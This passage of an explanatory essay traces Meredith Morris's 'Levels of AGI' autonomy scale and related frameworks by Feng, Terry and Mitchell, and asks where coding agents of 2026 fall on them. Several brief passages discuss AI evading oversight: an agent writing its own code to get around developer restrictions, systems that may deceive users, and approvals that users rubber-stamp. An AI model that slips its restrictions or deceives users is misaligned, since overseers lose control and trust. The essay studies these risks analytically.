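They think two other problems would remain. One is that a participant can refuse to answer, complain, drop out or report unethical research to the authorities, but if developers use a model instead, those powers disappear or pass to the developers. This is particularly troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have excluded or exploited in the past.

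The second problem is about understanding. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that appears in a lab and bumps the mouse, and the computer records a two on a seven-point preference scale. A researcher would be wrong to count this as a preference, because nobody knows what, if anything, the alien prefers. With a human participant, the researcher can assume that the two of them would see the situation in much the same way if they traded places. Agnew and colleagues doubt that researchers can assume this of language models, even though the models learn from human writing.

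The people who build simulations agree with much of this. *Social Simulacra* warns that the method "cannot and should not replace" engagement with real users, and *Generative Agents* has a similar warning. Park and his co-authors recommend simulations for early design work, when participants are hard to find, or for tests that would put people at risk. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an example of the last use. To plan for emergencies, its research team simulated about 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony in a stadium, where a realistic test with a real crowd could be dangerous.

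The builders have made some progress on misrepresentation. In the 2024 study, the gap in survey accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 12.35 percentage points when simulations used only demographics. Interviews reduced it to 7.85 points, which is still considerable. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief by members of the same team, acknowledges that the technology is still some distance from reliable use.

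The researchers addressed participation by asking for consent. The 1,052 participants knew that researchers would build models of them, and for 25 years after the study they can ask to have their data removed. Researchers need approval to get a particular person's simulated answers to new questions. This gives participants more control than they would have over a model that imitates them without their consent. But they have no say in what researchers ask their simulations, and Agnew and colleagues want participants to help set the agenda.

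The objection about power is weaker against Social Simulacra than against simulated opinion research. SimReddit helps a designer prepare for trolls, and the designer can still consult real members before and after the forum opens. An opinion poll, by contrast, is meant to collect the participants' own answers. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and Gallup has begun researching whether simulated respondents could work for its business. Verasight is a survey company, so it has a commercial interest in whether simulations can replace human respondents.

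## How did this framing enter Morris's views on AGI and autonomy?

In November 2023 Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to grade progress toward AGI. One of them was Shane Legg, who had helped popularize the term "AGI" two decades earlier. They published the proposal as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) and revised it in September 2025.

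"Levels of AGI" cites "The Design Space of Generative Models" twice. The first citation is in the authors' explanation of why they prefer a series of levels to a single endpoint. They want each level to have its own tests, risks and changes to the interaction paradigm, meaning how a person and an AI system divide the work and the initiative. The second citation is in a passage on deploying AI, where they write that designers and users will settle on a mode of interaction that balances safety with other considerations.

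Neither citation points to a particular part of the earlier paper, which doesn't mention AGI. None of the seventeen rows in its two tables concerns autonomy. It does contain the premise that the interface affects who can use a model and how safely, and that the right interface depends on the users and their purpose. "Levels of AGI" adds a scale of capability, a separate scale of autonomy, and risks for each step. The citations show that Morris saw a connection, but not that the autonomy scale was based on the tables. A more obvious model is the industry standard for self-driving cars, which "Levels of AGI" mentions and which also runs from 0 to 5.

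### What capability unlocks

Morris and colleagues grade a system's capability by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and an Exceptional one reaches the 99th. Emerging, the grade below Competent, means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A grade can apply to one clearly defined task (Narrow AI) or to most cognitive tasks (AGI). In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

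The autonomy scale describes what the person and the AI each do.

| Autonomy level | Example | Capability likely to unlock it | A risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | sketching with a pencil | none | those that exist already |
| 1: AI as a tool, for routine subtasks | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills |
| 2: AI as a consultant, with a substantial role when asked | summarizing documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | too much trust |
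| 3: AI as a collaborator, on equal terms | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | treating the AI as a person |
| 4: AI as an expert, which leads while the person guides or helps | advancing science, as in protein folding | Expert AGI | mass job losses |
| 5: AI as an agent, fully autonomous | a personal assistant that works by itself | Exceptional AGI | misalignment |

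The third column gives the capability at which Morris and her co-authors expect people to successfully adopt each way of working. An AGI can unlock a way of working at a lower grade than a narrow system can because its abilities are uneven, and an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or even Expert at some tasks.

Their central claim is that greater capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Someone with access to an Expert AGI could still use it as a tool, or not use it at all. Similarly, they argue that even if fully self-driving cars become common, people might still want a car with no automation to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy the drive, or drive in weather that blinds the sensors.

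The clearest link with the 2022 paper is the example of DALL-E 2, although the example doesn't cite that paper. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert Narrow AI because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. It falls short of Exceptional because it gives hands the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. In practice, they write, it may be only Competent, because most users find prompting too complicated to get the best results. As evidence, they cite user studies and PromptBase, a marketplace where skilled prompt writers sell their work.

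The size of that drop is a guess. A market for prompts shows that some people will pay for help, but it doesn't show that bad prompts make a system that could draw like a top illustrator perform like an average one. The Expert rating is also doubtful, because the scale compares systems with *skilled* adults, and drawing better than most people is a much lower standard. Still, the example shows why the authors needed a second scale. They grade AGI by what a system could do, not by how well it does in use, so a bad interface can't lower its grade.

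Morris returned to the problem in *Prompting Considered Harmful* (2024), an opinion piece for Communications of the ACM. She wrote that prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models, then became the standard way for everyone else to use them. She considers it a poor user interface.

Some entries in the autonomy table fit badly. At level 4 the AI is supposed to lead, but AlphaFold, the protein-folding system that Morris and her coauthors rate as Superhuman, predicts a protein's structure from a sequence that a scientist gives it. That sounds like a consultant's role. The example seems to be at level 4 because AlphaFold performs its task so well, but Morris and her coauthors wanted to keep performance separate from autonomy.

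The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that a system can be highly automated and still leave people with a lot of control. Morris and colleagues call this idea compatible with their approach, but their single scale has no separate place for such systems, because each step up gives the AI more of the initiative.

### Agreeing with an AI on what, how and whether

Morris was also working with two of her co-authors from the design-space paper on a more detailed account of how people direct AI. In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2025), which first appeared in 2023 under another title, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues start from two difficulties that the design researcher Donald Norman had described for interactive systems in general. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to get a system to do what you want. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what the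 system did and whether it was what you wanted.

In ordinary software, a user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word. With generative AI, the user describes an outcome and the system works out how to produce it. Terry and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of alignment between a user and an AI:

- specification alignment: agreeing on what the AI should do
- process alignment: agreeing on how it should do it
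- evaluation alignment: helping the user verify and understand the result

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to write a to-do app. The request leaves out the programming language and most of the features, so the assistant might begin by describing the app it will write. It might then list the software libraries it will use, and finally run the app in a safe test environment so the user can try it.

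People don't have to settle all this in advance. When code is easy to generate, correcting a first attempt may be quicker than writing a full specification. Terry and colleagues make an exception for actions that are costly, affect safety or can't be undone. They say users should be able to check these beforehand. Users can also gain control over the process after the fact. In one system Terry and colleagues describe, the AI writes code for a spreadsheet user, and the software translates the code into steps in plain language. The user edits the steps, and the AI writes new code from them. Participants in a study found the steps helpful for understanding and debugging the code.

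The 2022 table had rows for what goes into a model and what comes out, but little about the steps in between. Process alignment covers those steps, including the user's ability to stop a running system. "Levels of AGI" cites this work by Terry and colleagues when it discusses the interfaces that highly autonomous AI would need. They cite "Levels of AGI" in return, but not the design-space paper. The documented influence on Morris's views on autonomy therefore comes from interactive alignment at least as much as from the two tables.

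Norman expected good design to bridge his gulfs, but Terry and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. A very general system may have more abilities than it can explain to a user. Even experts can't interpret how modern neural networks reach their results, and people may be unable to check the work of a system that outperforms them. In 2016, for example, Go experts needed detailed analysis to see that a surprising move by the program AlphaGo was excellent.

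They don't prove that these gaps can't be closed, and checking a result is often easier than understanding it. Someone can test whether an app works without being able to read its code. But if a user can't check the result either, the right to approve it offers little protection at any autonomy level.

### From AGI skeptic to "HCI for AGI"

Morris raised the same concern in *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?*, a talk she gave at a user-interface conference in the fall of 2023 and later at several universities. She asked how people could bridge the gulf of evaluation when an AI reaches an answer by methods that are unlike human reasoning or too complex for one person to follow. She also asked how to design interfaces for systems that may deceive their users, intentionally or not, and how to evaluate technologies that could have unexpected effects on society after release. She argued that HCI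 must not become a "second class citizen" to AI.

Morris used the talk to describe how she had gone from being an AGI skeptic to expecting it soon, though her forecast varies between abstracts. For her December 2023 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, she put AGI "within five years", or by the end of 2028. In an abstract for the University of British Columbia, she put it "within a decade". The two estimates are compatible, and because the second is undated, they don't show whether her expectations changed. She left the forecast out of the 2024 abstract for Princeton.

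In *HCI for AGI* (2025), a feature article in ACM Interactions, Morris set out a research agenda with seven areas. Three concern what people use (interaction techniques, interface designs and the physical form of devices), and four concern how researchers work (design methods, evaluation methods, benchmarking and data collection). Several have precedents in her earlier work. The 2022 paper's table of inputs and outputs deals with interaction techniques and interface designs, and its table of models as a prototyping material has similarities to the areas on design and evaluation methods. "Levels of AGI" called for benchmarks based on tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. These similarities in subject don't show that she derived the agenda from the tables.

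Morris gave a lecture with the same title at the University of Washington in January 2026. It covered the same seven areas and kept the 2025 abstract's emphasis on making AI useful and usable, increasing its benefits and understanding how to reduce its harms. But she now also presented the areas as ways to "facilitate progress toward and adoption of advanced AI", which gives HCI researchers a part in bringing about AGI as well as in preparing people for it.

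### Autonomy as the designer's decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington propose a scale based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without the user's involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they use the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

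| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request. |
| 2 | collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice. The user can request changes but may not be able to take over. |
| 4 | approver | The agent asks only for things it can't settle alone, such as a password or approval of the report's format. |
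| 5 | observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can watch, or shut it off. |

The word "consultant" can confuse readers comparing the two scales, because Morris uses it for an AI that waits for a person to ask, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person who waits for the AI to ask.

"Levels of AGI" explicitly allows people to choose less autonomy than a system could handle, and says that developers might build an AGI and decide not to deploy it autonomously. Feng and colleagues, who build on Morris's human-centered approach, are therefore not quite fair when they suggest that earlier frameworks, including hers, associate powerful capabilities only with high autonomy. Both teams agree that a very capable system can work under close supervision.

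They differ more about weak systems. Feng and colleagues think an agent with modest abilities can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator might run many calculations in the background without supervision. They would say it has high autonomy but low agency, because it has few ways to act. Morris's table has no obvious place for such an agent, since level 5 requires at least Exceptional AGI. Her scale is about when people can safely and usefully hand over broad responsibility, and it covers little of the small jobs that software already does alone.

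Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy. Testers first run an agent on a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen success rate, they repeat the test with a user who can give approvals, then one who can give advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. This would be more informative than an ordinary benchmark, but it makes the level depend on capability again. An agent designed to run without supervision could fail the first round because it isn't capable enough, and testers would then assign it a lower level.

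They suggest that independent bodies could use such evidence to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. But a certificate would not guarantee careful supervision. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as risky as one that needs none. They also worry that users will approve requests without thinking, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

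### Should anyone build level 5?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They rank systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and then how long to continue, and at the highest, it creates and runs new code.

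Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, then considered how greater autonomy would affect fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They found that autonomy could increase some benefits, such as how much an agent helps, but that it also increased risks to safety, security and privacy. Developers who control which code an agent can run can block dangerous actions such as contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code might find a way around those restrictions. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

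The missile case is a good argument for independent checks, but the paper doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at different levels of autonomy. More human control isn't always safer. In Anthropic's test, a second model stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that people still chose the second model and set its rules, which is different from letting an agent escape all limits.

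Morris and her co-authors say a level 5 system must be able to act "in an aligned fashion" without constant oversight and consult people when appropriate. This condition makes their position closer to Mitchell's than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests, but it conflicts with their table, which lists misalignment as a risk of level 5. If alignment is part of the definition, a misaligned system working alone isn't at level 5. The condition makes more sense as a requirement for deploying such a system than as a description of every system that runs without supervision.

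Morris differs from Mitchell and colleagues mainly over who decides when a person gets involved. Morris's level 5 leaves much of that judgment to the AI. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the power to say no, including to AGI if anyone builds it. Feng and colleagues would not count an AI that consults people when necessary as fully autonomous, because their level 5 agent never asks for help.

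Mitchell also contributed to a broader objection by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who argue against treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research and cite "Levels of AGI" for that description. But a scale of autonomy doesn't depend on this goal. Feng and colleagues built theirs without grading progress toward AGI.

### Where do the agents of late 2026 fall?

The programming agent Claude Code fits different levels of Morris's scale depending on how it is used. When a user and the agent work out a plan together, it is close to a collaborator. When it then carries out dozens of steps and the user only offers corrections, it fits level 4. A scheduled task can start without a new request, but the user has still chosen the job and its limits. Most uses of Claude Code fall below level 5, even though that level is called "AI as an Agent".

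Anthropic's figures suggest that many users had moved up the autonomy scale before the company made automatic review the default. They were supposed to supervise each step, but they approved nearly every request, so the agent did much of the work without a real check. Many users now start at the higher level.

If the level can change from one task to the next, classifying sessions may be better than classifying products. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, takes this approach. Its five grades of human control range from an AI that handles the task alone to one that can't function without continuous human involvement.

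*Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. That is reasonable if the term means a general assistant that meets Morris's condition. It is less clear under Mitchell's definition, because Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code. However, its permissions still limit what that code can do, which keeps it below the top of Mitchell's scale.

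In programming, the levels of autonomy have become available in roughly the order that Morris and colleagues predicted. In 2023 they gave code generation as an example of AI as a consultant, and by 2026 users could hand over whole tasks. But the same product now offers both collaboration and delegation, so users can move to the next level without spending years at the previous one.

It is harder to test whether each level arrived with the predicted capability. The table associates level 4 with Expert AGI, but Morris and her colleagues allow an uneven system to reach higher autonomy in the tasks it does best, so early success in programming would not contradict the table. They also left open which tasks an AGI test should include and how many a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats their levels as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities,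 with a framework for testing AI systems against it. Without an agreed test of that kind, nobody can tell whether level 4 arrived before the capability the table associates with it.
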